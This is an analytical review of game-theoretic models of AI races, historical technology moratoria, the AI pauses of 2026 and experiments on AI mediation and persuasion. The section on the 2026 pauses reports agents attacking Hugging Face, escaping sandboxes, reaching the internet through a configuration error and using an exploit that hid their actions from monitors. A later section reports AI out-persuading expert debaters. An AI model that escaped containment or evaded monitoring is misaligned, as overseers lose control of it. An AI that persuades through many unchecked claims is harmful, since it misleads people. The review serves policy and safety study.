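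### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, focuses on the desire to win. He starts from real options, the approach Dixit and Pindyck used in their factory example, in which uncertainty usually favours waiting. He then asks what happens when the first player takes nearly the whole prize and a failure ruins both players.

In his model, AGI is worth V if it is aligned, and V fluctuates over time. Deploying it costs I. The probability π that it is aligned starts at zero and rises with the time spent on safety research, quickly at first and then more slowly. If it is misaligned, each player loses D, the ruin parameter. The leader, who deploys first, gets a share 1 − S of the value. The follower gets S, which Tan expects to be close to zero. Their expected payoffs are

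leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

A player wants to lead as soon as the leader's payoff is larger. Both payoffs contain the expected loss from ruin, (1 − π)D, so it cancels, and the players deploy once V passes

I / ((1 − 2S)π).

The size of the catastrophe has dropped out. But deployment has a positive expected value for the leader only once V passes

(I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π),

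which rises with D. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region. Inside it, each player deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so.

Suppose I is 10, π is 0.8, D is 100 and the winner takes everything. The players deploy once V reaches 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value only when V is above 37.5. At a V of 30, the leader expects −6 and the follower −20, so each would rather lead. If D is 1,000, the players still deploy at 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value only above 262.5. A larger shared danger therefore widens the range of V in which the players deploy at an expected loss.

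Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that refrains from a first strike avoids the war, so the harm of war is a reason not to strike. In his AGI race, holding back doesn't spare a player from ruin, because its rival deploys anyway and the ruin reaches everyone.

Tan's result depends mostly on the assumption that the game ends only when somebody deploys. In the example, both players would get zero if neither deployed, which is better than −6, but his game has no such outcome. He defends the choice by saying that the race is already under way. He contrasts his model with one from the research organisation RAND, in which players choose before the race begins and mutual restraint can be stable if the loss from misalignment would exceed the gain from going first. The two models differ mainly on whether rivals can still choose to stop. The real-options setting also matters less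 than it seems to, because Tan compares payoffs at a single moment and the fluctuations in V do not affect his thresholds. He shows how the option to wait can become worthless, but leaves pricing it to later work and does not show what it is worth when the rival might also wait.

Distrust of the rival's ability to align AGI encourages earlier deployment. Suppose a player puts its own chance of aligning AGI at 80% and its rival's at 70%. With D at 100, going first then has an extra benefit of 10, which cancels the cost of deploying, so this player would deploy AGI of any positive value. The ruin parameter matters again here, but now the player who fears catastrophe most deploys earliest. Tan therefore doubts that a limited AI disaster would slow the race by itself. If each side believed it was the safer one, the disaster might speed the race up.

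### Liability and shared prizes

A penalty that falls only on the leader does not cancel out. In Tan's model, if the leader faces a penalty of 2D when its AGI proves misaligned, it deploys only when the two players together expect to gain, which in the example requires V to reach 62.5. The penalty is 2D because both players suffer the ruin. A penalty of D would raise the threshold only to 37.5, the point at which the leader would gain if there were no penalty.

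Nobody could pay twice the damage from global ruin, as Tan concedes, and nobody would be left to collect it after an extinction. He suggests that developers deposit money before deployment and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. His formula, however, applies the penalty only when the AGI is misaligned. If the leader were certain to lose the deposit by deploying without a certificate, it could be smaller, at 2(1 − π)D, or 40 instead of 200 in the example. Even that would be too large to demand for real catastrophes, but a smaller deposit would still raise the trigger somewhat. It would do least to deter a developer that expected to dominate the world by winning.

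Sharing the prize addresses that motive. As S rises towards one half, the players gain less and less by being first, and the trigger rises without limit. The critical share is

S\* = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D),

which is 0.4 in the example. With that share, the players deploy at the same V at which deployment becomes worthwhile for the leader and for both together. They can then afford to wait while safety research raises π, so the option to wait has value again. Tan's suggested instrument is a windfall clause, a treaty that would redistribute the gains from AGI. The difficulty is the one MacAskill and Moorhouse raised about sharing power, that the winner has no incentive to honour the deal afterwards.

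Tan also considers inspection. If a developer can verify that its rival is years from deploying, it can go back to asking whether deployment is worthwhile in itself. But near the end of the race, a lagging country may learn from the same inspection that it is about to lose everything, and deploy an unsafe system in desperation. Tan would therefore combine inspection with a shared prize.

### How far two firms go

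At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with this exchange and models two firms that can stop.

Both firms advance their technology at the same steady pace until they stop, and stopping is permanent. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. A firm that has stopped keeps earning from what it has built. A disaster would end both firms' profits for good. It can happen only while at least one firm is still advancing, and its likelihood at any moment depends on the more advanced firm's technology. In this model stopping is irreversible, whereas in the argument for the tools-first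 order, building is.

A firm without rivals keeps developing the technology as long as the proportional growth rate of its profits exceeds the rate at which disaster threatens. Competition pushes development further, but only up to a limit. The lower bound on where firms stop is the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had never started. The upper bound is the point at which a firm would stop if it wrongly believed its rival was about to stop for good. This firm is too optimistic because it expects to pull ahead alone, so if even it would stop, continuing makes no sense for anyone. A firm that stops at the upper bound also knows that its rival, seeing that its competitor has stopped, will want to stop too.

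In one of their examples, the firms compete for shares of a growing prize. If the shares did not depend on technology, both bounds would be about 1.0 units of time. With the rivalry, they are about 1.9 and 3.5, and the rate of danger at the upper bound is more than two and a half times as high as it would be without the rivalry. A more dangerous technology moves both bounds earlier, so shared danger restrains these firms. It has no such effect in Tan's model, because one player's restraint never leads the other to stop.

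Fudenberg and Koh assume that the danger ends when development stops and that firms cannot resume, and both assumptions may make stopping look easier than it is. If the danger persists after development stops, as a state risk would, firms have reason to stop only if continuing would increase it. A severe but steady danger would not stop the race, and firms that already face a high risk race for longer because they have less of a future to protect. If firms could resume after stopping, the upper bound would no longer hold. Threats to resume might sustain a longer race, or they might sustain an earlier stop by deterring cheating. Most proposed AI pauses are reversible, and Fudenberg and Koh are still working on that case.

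### When transparency hurts

Fudenberg and Koh next drop the assumption that each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and let the news arrive after a random delay. In a simplified example where the firms would prefer to stop immediately if both did, they could both race forever if the delay averages more than 15 units of time, which makes disaster certain, but they could also both stop. If detection is fast enough, they always stop, and the expected overshoot past the upper bound is roughly proportional to the delay.

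Then they add distrust. Each firm believes that its rival may be a type that never stops, whatever happens. With an average delay of two units in the same example, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational:

- Below about 9%, both firms always race until disaster.
- Between about 9% and 17%, they may both stop at once or both race forever.
- Above about 17%, stopping at once is still possible, and there is a limit on the chance that two rational firms race forever, which falls quickly as trust rises.

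These thresholds are low because racing in the example is so destructive that a joint stop is worth over eight times as much. They are not estimates of how much trust real companies need.

At intermediate levels of trust, faster news about whether a rival has stopped can destroy cooperation. Suppose two laboratories agree to halt on the same day, and each suspects the other may be lying. If confirming the other's halt would take two years, waiting for proof would mean two more years of dangerous development, so each may as well keep its promise. If it would take six months, each may prefer to carry on until it has proof, and then neither halts. If it would take a week, one laboratory can halt first, because a rational rival will soon see this and follow. Faster news therefore makes it harder for rivals to stop together but easier for one to stop first, and at moderate speeds it may have ruined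 the first arrangement without yet making the second attractive.

If each firm in the example puts the chance that the other is rational at about 8%, they can stop together when news takes more than about 2.3 units to arrive on average. With a delay between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, they always race to disaster. With a shorter delay, stopping becomes possible again, but even with almost instant news, the chance that two rational firms race forever is only guaranteed to be no more than about 30%. Better trust or much faster inspection would also solve the problem, so this doesn't make secrecy a good policy. But inspections that are only moderately quick could harm a treaty that relies on a shared starting date.

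### Rival states

The two states in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* choose between racing and pausing. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a win by racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe. The paper's formulas give two thresholds when the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology. If a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race. If it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does. Between these thresholds, it is stable for both to race or for both to pause, so the outcome depends on trust. If one state is far ahead, it may pause while the other races to overtake it.

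In this model, even if both states pause, one of them eventually builds superintelligence safely. The moratorium is therefore only a delay, and neither state can choose a permanent ban. The paper lists as a limitation that the race ends with the first success, when in reality the loser might go on to build its own.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how long two states could keep a joint pause. In the model, one country is six months ahead, and the follower initially makes 81% of its progress by picking up the leader's ideas. If the leader pauses alone, the follower has fewer and fewer of those ideas left to pick up and takes 12 months to draw level.

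If both countries halt, each is better off than in a race but is tempted to advance in secret. With Gan's illustrative payoffs, a country gets 2.5 if both halt, 3.2 if it breaks out without a timely response and 1 if both race. A 32% chance of catching a breakout in time is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, though 68% of attempted breakouts would still succeed. Available computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the follower could catch up in 8.6 months after one year of pausing and in 5.7 months after two. Inspectors must therefore find a breakout sooner as the pause goes on. After 18.9 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than the countries will pay, since neither will spend more on it than it gains from the agreement. Both countries could still end up racing at any point.

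The exact number of months depends on invented payoffs, but the direction is useful to know. A pause becomes harder to sustain if computing power keeps growing. In Gan's model, the follower's catch-up time would not shrink if the treaty also froze the stock of chips, which is a reason for the broader limits in some treaty proposals.

### What this means for each order

The tools-first order requires every capable rival to stop. In Tan's model, a player that stops to think becomes the follower. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can safely stop first only if its rival is likely to notice and likely to be rational. A company can stop first for a short time, as Anthropic did when it postponed training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). But a lead is far too short to allow decades or centuries of reflection.

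The practical advantage of the aligned-AI-first order is that someone can begin it without waiting for anybody's agreement. But whoever finishes first may then decide what happens next. In Gan's simulation, a 24-month joint pause leaves a 7% risk of catastrophe if the first country to finish can also end the danger from the other's programme, and a 79% risk if both programmes run to completion. A country able to shut down its rival's programme could also decide alone whether anyone builds superintelligence. If its AI was aligned with its government and that government was wise, humanity might do well, but other countries would no longer have any say in the choice.

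Stopping at AI of roughly human ability is the real plan most like Fudenberg and Koh's model, because both sides keep the benefits of what they have built. Even under this plan, rivals would usually go further before stopping than one careful developer would.

### What the models leave out

In most of these models a state is a single player with fixed interests. *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, reported that President Trump had dismissed fears about AI safety as a "hoax" days after the heads of the leading American companies called for a slower pace. In Global Times' *Why rivals Altman, Musk and Amodei made a rare joint call* (2026), Chinese experts read the companies' call as an attempt to contain China. An offer to stop can fail because the other side doubts its motive, even if both sides agree about the danger. Fudenberg and Koh's irrational type, which never stops, captures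 a little of this, but a suspicious government might stop.

Public opinion could change the payoffs directly, because a government might lose votes by racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* does not include this effect, and it says that short-term electoral interests may conflict with a country's long-term ones. It does cite polling, including a finding that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, as evidence that the perceived harm from losing control is rising.

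No side in these models can reflect and conclude that it should never build superintelligence. The players weigh danger against advantage, and the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model already know how dangerous each level of technology is. According to UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, a Chinese-language report, OpenAI's leaders say that they would rather give up superintelligence than build it at the expense of human control. If only one company reached that conclusion, its rivals would still build unless its reasons persuaded them. What one country learns by reflecting can change what others want, which a model with fixed payoffs cannot show. This may be the main way one country's reflection could help keep open the option of never building.

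The models also leave out the AI inspectors that might police a ban. In Gan's example, halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause from 18.9 months to 31.8, while doubling it prevents any agreement. His calculation counts the resources that monitoring uses but not the secrets a country gives away by admitting inspectors. AI inspectors that kept those secrets could reduce both the resources used and the secrets lost, but the same AI might help a cheating country catch up faster. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and stopping it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than the countries in the example would pay for.

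## Evidence from past moratoria, recent AI pauses and experiments

The race models show what rivals would do under assumed payoffs. In practice, people have held back from technologies that some people wanted, and in 2026 the leading AI companies paused some of their own work for days or weeks. Researchers have also begun to measure how much AI helps people think together and how far it can push them towards an answer. Nobody has tried a reflection lasting centuries, but this evidence tests several of the models' assumptions.

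### Technologies people held back from

Katja Grace argued in a December 2022 essay for AI Impacts that people who fear a dangerous machine should at least consider not building it while they are unsure how dangerous it is. She supported this partly with a list of valuable technologies that people had slowed or given up. AI Impacts has since collected such cases in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which covers situations in which someone could have expected substantial value from a technology but declined it because it would harm others.

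The best-known pause that ended was in genetic engineering. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other biologists asked scientists worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. One kind would have given bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other would have put genes from animal viruses into bacteria. Researchers seem to have complied. The pause ended about seven months later, in February 1975, when about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume under safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. By 1978 researchers had made human insulin in bacteria, so the delay did little harm.

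The scientists at Asilomar were formally free to decide either way, but most wanted to do the experiments, and hardly anyone there argued for giving them up. Cambridge, Massachusetts, is a better test. Its city council stopped some of this research in 1976, and a board of local residents, most of them not scientists, studied the question for several months and recommended that the work go ahead with extra safeguards. This is the closest of these cases to the tools-first order, because people halted, learned and then chose. The city could have enforced a refusal within its borders, but it could not have stopped the same experiments elsewhere.

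People have held back from human reproductive cloning for much longer. After scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned Dolly the sheep, President Clinton barred federal money for cloning a human being, and Britain outlawed the practice in 2001. There is no worldwide treaty, only a non-binding United Nations declaration from 2005, and the United States has no federal law banning the practice. Yet nobody has produced a verified cloned baby in almost thirty years. Governments can still choose either way, though bans have become harder to enforce because researchers in Shanghai cloned monkeys in 2018. Waiting has mainly hurt people who could not have had a genetically related child any other way. Few others wanted the technology, and no country feared being overpowered by a rival that used it.

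Biological weapons are closer to AI in that respect. The United States renounced them in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975. More than 180 countries have joined, but the treaty has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. An accidental release of anthrax in the city of Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people in 1979, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. The countries that kept their word lost little, because the weapons were unreliable and several of them had nuclear weapons anyway. They could also have left the treaty at three months' notice. But if seventeen years of undetected cheating had given the Soviet Union permanent dominance, everyone else would have lost that choice.

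The retreat from nuclear power best shows how waiting can make an option harder to take up again. Germany's government agreed with power companies in 2000 to phase it out, extended the reactors' lives in 2010, reversed that decision after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and closed the last three reactors in April 2023. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the closures after Fukushima caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mainly from air pollution by the coal plants that replaced some of the lost power. A country can legally return to nuclear power, but it first has to rebuild the skills and suppliers. After decades with almost no new reactor orders, American companies finished two in Georgia in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the planned cost.

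A halt to AI might weaken the option to build more slowly, or not at all, if chips kept improving in the meantime. Barnett worries about a sudden leap after a pause, which is almost the reverse of what happened to the nuclear industry. The option of building carefully might still weaken, since safety teams disperse as easily as reactor engineers do.

The largest temptation examined in AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* is geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, for instance by spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. The page estimates its value at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century and says restraint began in either 1974 or 2006. Opposition among scientists has held back research that might have made others enthusiastic. In 2024, Harvard researchers gave up a planned balloon experiment after years of objections. Governments can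 still choose whether to use geoengineering, but they know less about it than they might have. This is a discouraging precedent for the tools-first order, because reluctance to use the technology also limited the research that people would have learned from.

Caution can also cause deaths that nobody counts. Grace's essay notes that American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. The bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Nobody knows how many deaths the ban caused, since the vaccines might not have worked. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) draws on Jeffrey Heninger's case studies, which include human challenge trials. In these trials, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or treatment. They might have shown sooner which COVID-19 vaccines worked.

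### Problems with the sample

These cases show that people can decline a technology that somebody wants. They do not show how often people do so, because nobody has a list of all the technologies that people were tempted by, including the ones they went on to build. Looking only at the cases where people declined makes restraint seem more common than it is, but historians may also undercount restraint because technologies that people abandoned early leave few records.

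It is also hard to tell restraint from lack of interest. Cloning babies was dangerous, and few people wanted to do it. Armies had doubts about germ weapons before diplomats banned them. Nuclear power became expensive, partly because of safety rules and partly for other reasons, so its decline reflects both moral concern and ordinary financial reasons. AI Impacts tries to address this by counting a case only if the technology's value was substantial and the worry was about other people, but somebody still has to judge how valuable an unbuilt technology would have been.

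The strongest case that historical examples of restraint are relevant to AI comes from writers who want restraint. *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, an online essay, uses these examples to argue that building AGI is a choice rather than an inevitability. It also concedes that the analogies are imperfect and expresses doubt that a pause on all frontier AI development is feasible. None of the historical cases offered a prize as large as the one governments and companies expect from superintelligence, and in none of them would a single defector have decided the outcome for everyone.

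The oldest of these cases is also only about fifty years old. Together they give some evidence that people could wait the couple of decades Tegmark has in mind, but they are almost no guide to Ord's thousands of years, because no existing institution has maintained a technological ban against strong incentives for even a century.

### The AI pauses of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its safety measures to the capability of its models. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Tan's model predicts that a company in a race will behave this way. Yet both Anthropic and OpenAI then stopped some of their work during the year,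 for the reasons and periods described below.

| Company | What stopped | How long | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Release of its Mythos model | February to June | Release |
| OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for its latest models | Two weeks in August | Training resumed |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | Both resumed, with internet access barred |
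| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended, from late September | Training of frontier models continued from October |
| Anthropic | Initial training of its next model | At least six weeks from November | Planned start in January 2027 |

The August pause followed an attack by OpenAI's own agents on the AI company Hugging Face, as Axios reported that month in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused again. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training. The pause lasted 11 days, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training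 after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI said the agents had escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, though it found no route they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors.

During the 11-day pause, OpenAI learned something it could act on about whether its safeguards would hold, but nobody used the time to ask whether the company should be training such models. Outsiders could check only part of the result. In a pilot review earlier in the year, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research had found an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that the two groups had not verified the fixes.

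OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists this decision with incidents from July onwards in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into other organisations' systems, several of them during security tests. The pauses were thus mostly responses to visible failures.

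### A slowdown without a stop

Anthropic's delay in November was different, since the company said no incident had prompted it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slower pace in September. He proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators (independent inspectors with almost the same access as employees), that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) adds legislative proposals and announces that Anthropic has moved the start of its next training run from November to January.

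Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that, alongside the delay, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make the next one more capable. Amodei wants a law that would require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days and let a regulator extend that period. He calls it a speed limit against full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would build their successors without human involvement. The wait would give human researchers time to examine each new model.

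Of the measures in these proposals, an extendable wait comes closest to keeping open the option of never building superintelligence, because it would give a public body the legal power to prolong the delay repeatedly. Amodei does not intend it for that purpose. He writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great and safe development is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. That condition does not address the concern that even a safe superintelligence might be a mistake.

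Critics of Amodei's proposed delay raise different objections. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes for the AI Futures Project that very low risk would require many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China allows. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international agreement. If China appeared determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

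Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter article, doubts that outsiders can confirm the delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the day training begins. The company had told investors in October, before its shares went on sale, that it had put off a training run "for more than a month". The newsletter concedes that a false statement to investors would carry legal risk, so some delay probably did occur. The objection still matters because rivals cannot trust a pause they cannot verify, and even a sincere delay may give them no reason to copy it.

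The delay also seems to have done Anthropic little financial harm in the short run. Its shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, according to an Associated Press report in WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The newsletter points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise may have had nothing to do with the essay. A six-week delay is easier to bear than losing a race, and Anthropic can end it whenever it likes.

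A six-week delay would use up a substantial part of a lead. Amodei says the leading American companies are usually a few months apart at most, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six months to a year. Six weeks is about 12% to 23% of a lead of six months to a year. The progress given up in each week of delay is also growing. METR estimated after a visit that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that is right, the company gives up as much progress in six weeks as it would have in twelve weeks of 2025. Its researchers don't read or debate any faster than before, so a pause of fixed length gives them no more time to understand a larger advance.

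### Starting from agents already in use

By late 2026 companies had already deployed AI agents that pursue tasks over long stretches with little supervision. OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and Anthropic's use of Claude to write software in place of outside products pushed down the shares of Salesforce, Adobe and Workday, according to Mynavi News. A few years ago, people who proposed a period of deliberation with tool AI could assume that it would begin by leaving such agents unbuilt. On the narrow definition of tool AI, companies would now have to start by withdrawing systems that their customers rely on.

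None of the 2026 pauses did this. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic released new models in September and November while calling for a slower pace. The historical cases are not much help either, since people mostly gave up things that few of them used. Germany did withdraw nuclear power, but it took 23 years. Governments were quicker to phase out the gases that damaged the ozone layer, under a 1987 treaty, because chemical companies could supply substitutes. Narrow AI tools might replace some agents, but probably not those that users value because they need no supervision.

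The proposal to freeze capability at a given year's level avoids most of this difficulty, since today's agents would stay in use. People would then deliberate alongside systems that can already act on their own, so the two orders would differ only in degree. Much would depend on how these systems affect deliberation, which experiments can begin to measure.

### Whether AI helps groups deliberate

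In the best-known experiment, Tessler et al. trained an AI mediator on the opinions of small groups in Britain and tested it with 5,734 participants (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, *Science*, 2024). Each person wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model wrote many possible statements for the group. Another predicted how each member would rank them, and the system combined the predicted rankings like votes to choose a winner. Participants then criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

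Participants modestly preferred the AI's statements to those that human mediators wrote from the same opinions. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that a little over 56% chose the AI's version. Groups were also less divided afterwards, whereas people who only read each other's opinions were not. A later paper by several of the same researchers, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), adds that the system gave minorities proportionate weight when it first summarised opinions and more than proportionate weight after it had processed the critiques, which may or may not be a fault, depending on one's view of fairness.

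The main attraction of AI mediation is speed. Tessler and colleagues describe how American officials, doctors and patients rewrote the rules for allocating donated kidneys through public consultation. People praised the result, but the process took 20 years. If one formula for one organ takes that long, humanity could use help deciding about superintelligence. But the experiment measured agreement, and a group can agree on something false. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* goes further and argues that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation, because Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher the system is named after, never held that discussion should aim at consensus.

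*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports a November 2026 experiment that did use questions with right answers, asking groups to pick the correct candidate from several. Groups without help succeeded in 15 of 46 cases (32.6%). Groups with an AI facilitator succeeded in 26 of 46 (56.5%), whether the AI dealt with members individually or with the whole group. The effect is encouraging but uncertain because there were so few groups. The odds of success may have risen by as little as 15% or by more than sixfold.

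This is some evidence that tools can improve the quality of reflection, but facilitated groups still chose wrongly more than 40% of the time on a question with a known answer. In the earlier worked example, a verdict on superintelligence had to be right about 70% of the time before following it was better than building at once. The two tasks are not comparable, and nobody can check a verdict on whether humanity should build superintelligence against a known answer.

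People can also like help that influences their decisions. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) reports two experiments in which groups divided money among charities, one varying the AI model that facilitated and the other its strategy. Facilitation did not significantly change how far the groups agreed, but participants preferred it to having no facilitator. It also shifted money towards particular charities and slightly reduced how much the participants discussed. A group that judged the process by how it felt, or by how much its members agreed, would have missed this influence.

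Deliberation is also hard to scale. AI can summarise thousands of opinions, but participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion moves on. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies human attention as the limit and explores having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. That would solve the problem of scale by moving towards the aligned-AI-first order, because AI would do part of the deliberating that the tools-first order reserves for humans.

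### How strongly AI persuades

There is much more evidence on persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations among 6,923 people, with analysis plans fixed in advance. In the main design, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted in writing with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

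The human persuaders had strong incentives to win. Ordinary online workers moved opinions 4.7 points more than the neutral chat did. The best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants moved them 7.2 points more, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them 8.3 points more. The debaters had helped choose the topics and had spent about eight paid hours preparing, but the AI beat them by 4.6 points. It beat the top tournament performers by 5.6. When 43 of the debaters returned after practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, they improved slightly, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points. No individual human's estimated effect exceeded the AI's average.

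The gap between the AI and the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length. Without the limit, the AI wrote 294 words a message almost instantly and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under the limit. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at noticing errors, as the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no connection with whether listeners felt that their partner had lied.

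Hackenburg and colleagues also asked people to donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by 6.6 pence, and AI increased them by 21.3 pence. So AI's advantage extended beyond stated opinions to actions, though donating part of a £1 bonus is a much smaller decision than changing one's life.

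These effects had faded when the researchers contacted people from the attitude experiments again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. Neither had a detectable later effect on donations. One conversation therefore does little lasting damage to people's judgement. This may not hold for a period of reflection in which everybody consulted the same chatbots every day, because the experiments did not measure repeated exposure. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, and people who have not signed up for a survey may resist persuasion more.

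The AI in these experiments was far below superintelligence and already beat the best human persuaders the researchers could find. The fear that advanced AI would steer people's reflection therefore now has evidence from existing systems. The tools-first order has the same problem if its tools include ordinary chatbots. Based on the experiment with the speed limit, its supporters could require AI advisers to write briefly and slowly. This would remove much of the persuasive advantage, but also some of the information that made the tool worth consulting.

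A limit on speed would not guarantee honesty or change who chooses the arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build persuasive AI could decide which positions their models will argue for. Those companies have an obvious stake in superintelligence, so a person who asks a commercial chatbot whether humanity should ever build it is using a product made by an interested party.

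### What people say they want

Opinion polls usually ask about waiting until AI is safe. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the campaigning organisation that Tegmark leads, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that it can be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support.

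The institute released a poll of 2,000 American adults at about the same time. Its headline figure of 64%, which *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites, combines people who wanted to wait for proof of safety with people who thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, so it does not show how many would choose "never". Only about 5% favoured fast development with little regulation. This is strong evidence that few Americans support the companies' present course, but weak evidence of support for any particular alternative.

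Public support for restricting AI depends greatly on how polls word the question. In a January 2025 YouGov poll of British adults, reported by *TIME*, 87% supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, while 60% supported outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans. In YouGov's 2023 surveys, between 58% and 61% of Americans supported a six-month pause. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, used a more neutral question that year and estimated support at 51%, with 25% opposed.

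Respondents who answer "never" may think that nobody could make superintelligence safe, or they may not want even a safe one. The tools-first order is meant to protect the second view. To find out how common that view is, pollsters would have to ask about a superintelligence that scientists agreed was safe, and mention what people would give up by forgoing it, such as cures that came later or not at all.

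These answers are first reactions, given before any of the reflection that both camps want, and they could change. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after a conversation with AI, compared with between 24% and 34% after a conversation with a human. Nobody has published a similar test on superintelligence. If opinions on it shift as easily, a poll taken after a few months of public discussion with chatbots would reflect the chatbots' influence as much as the public's own views.
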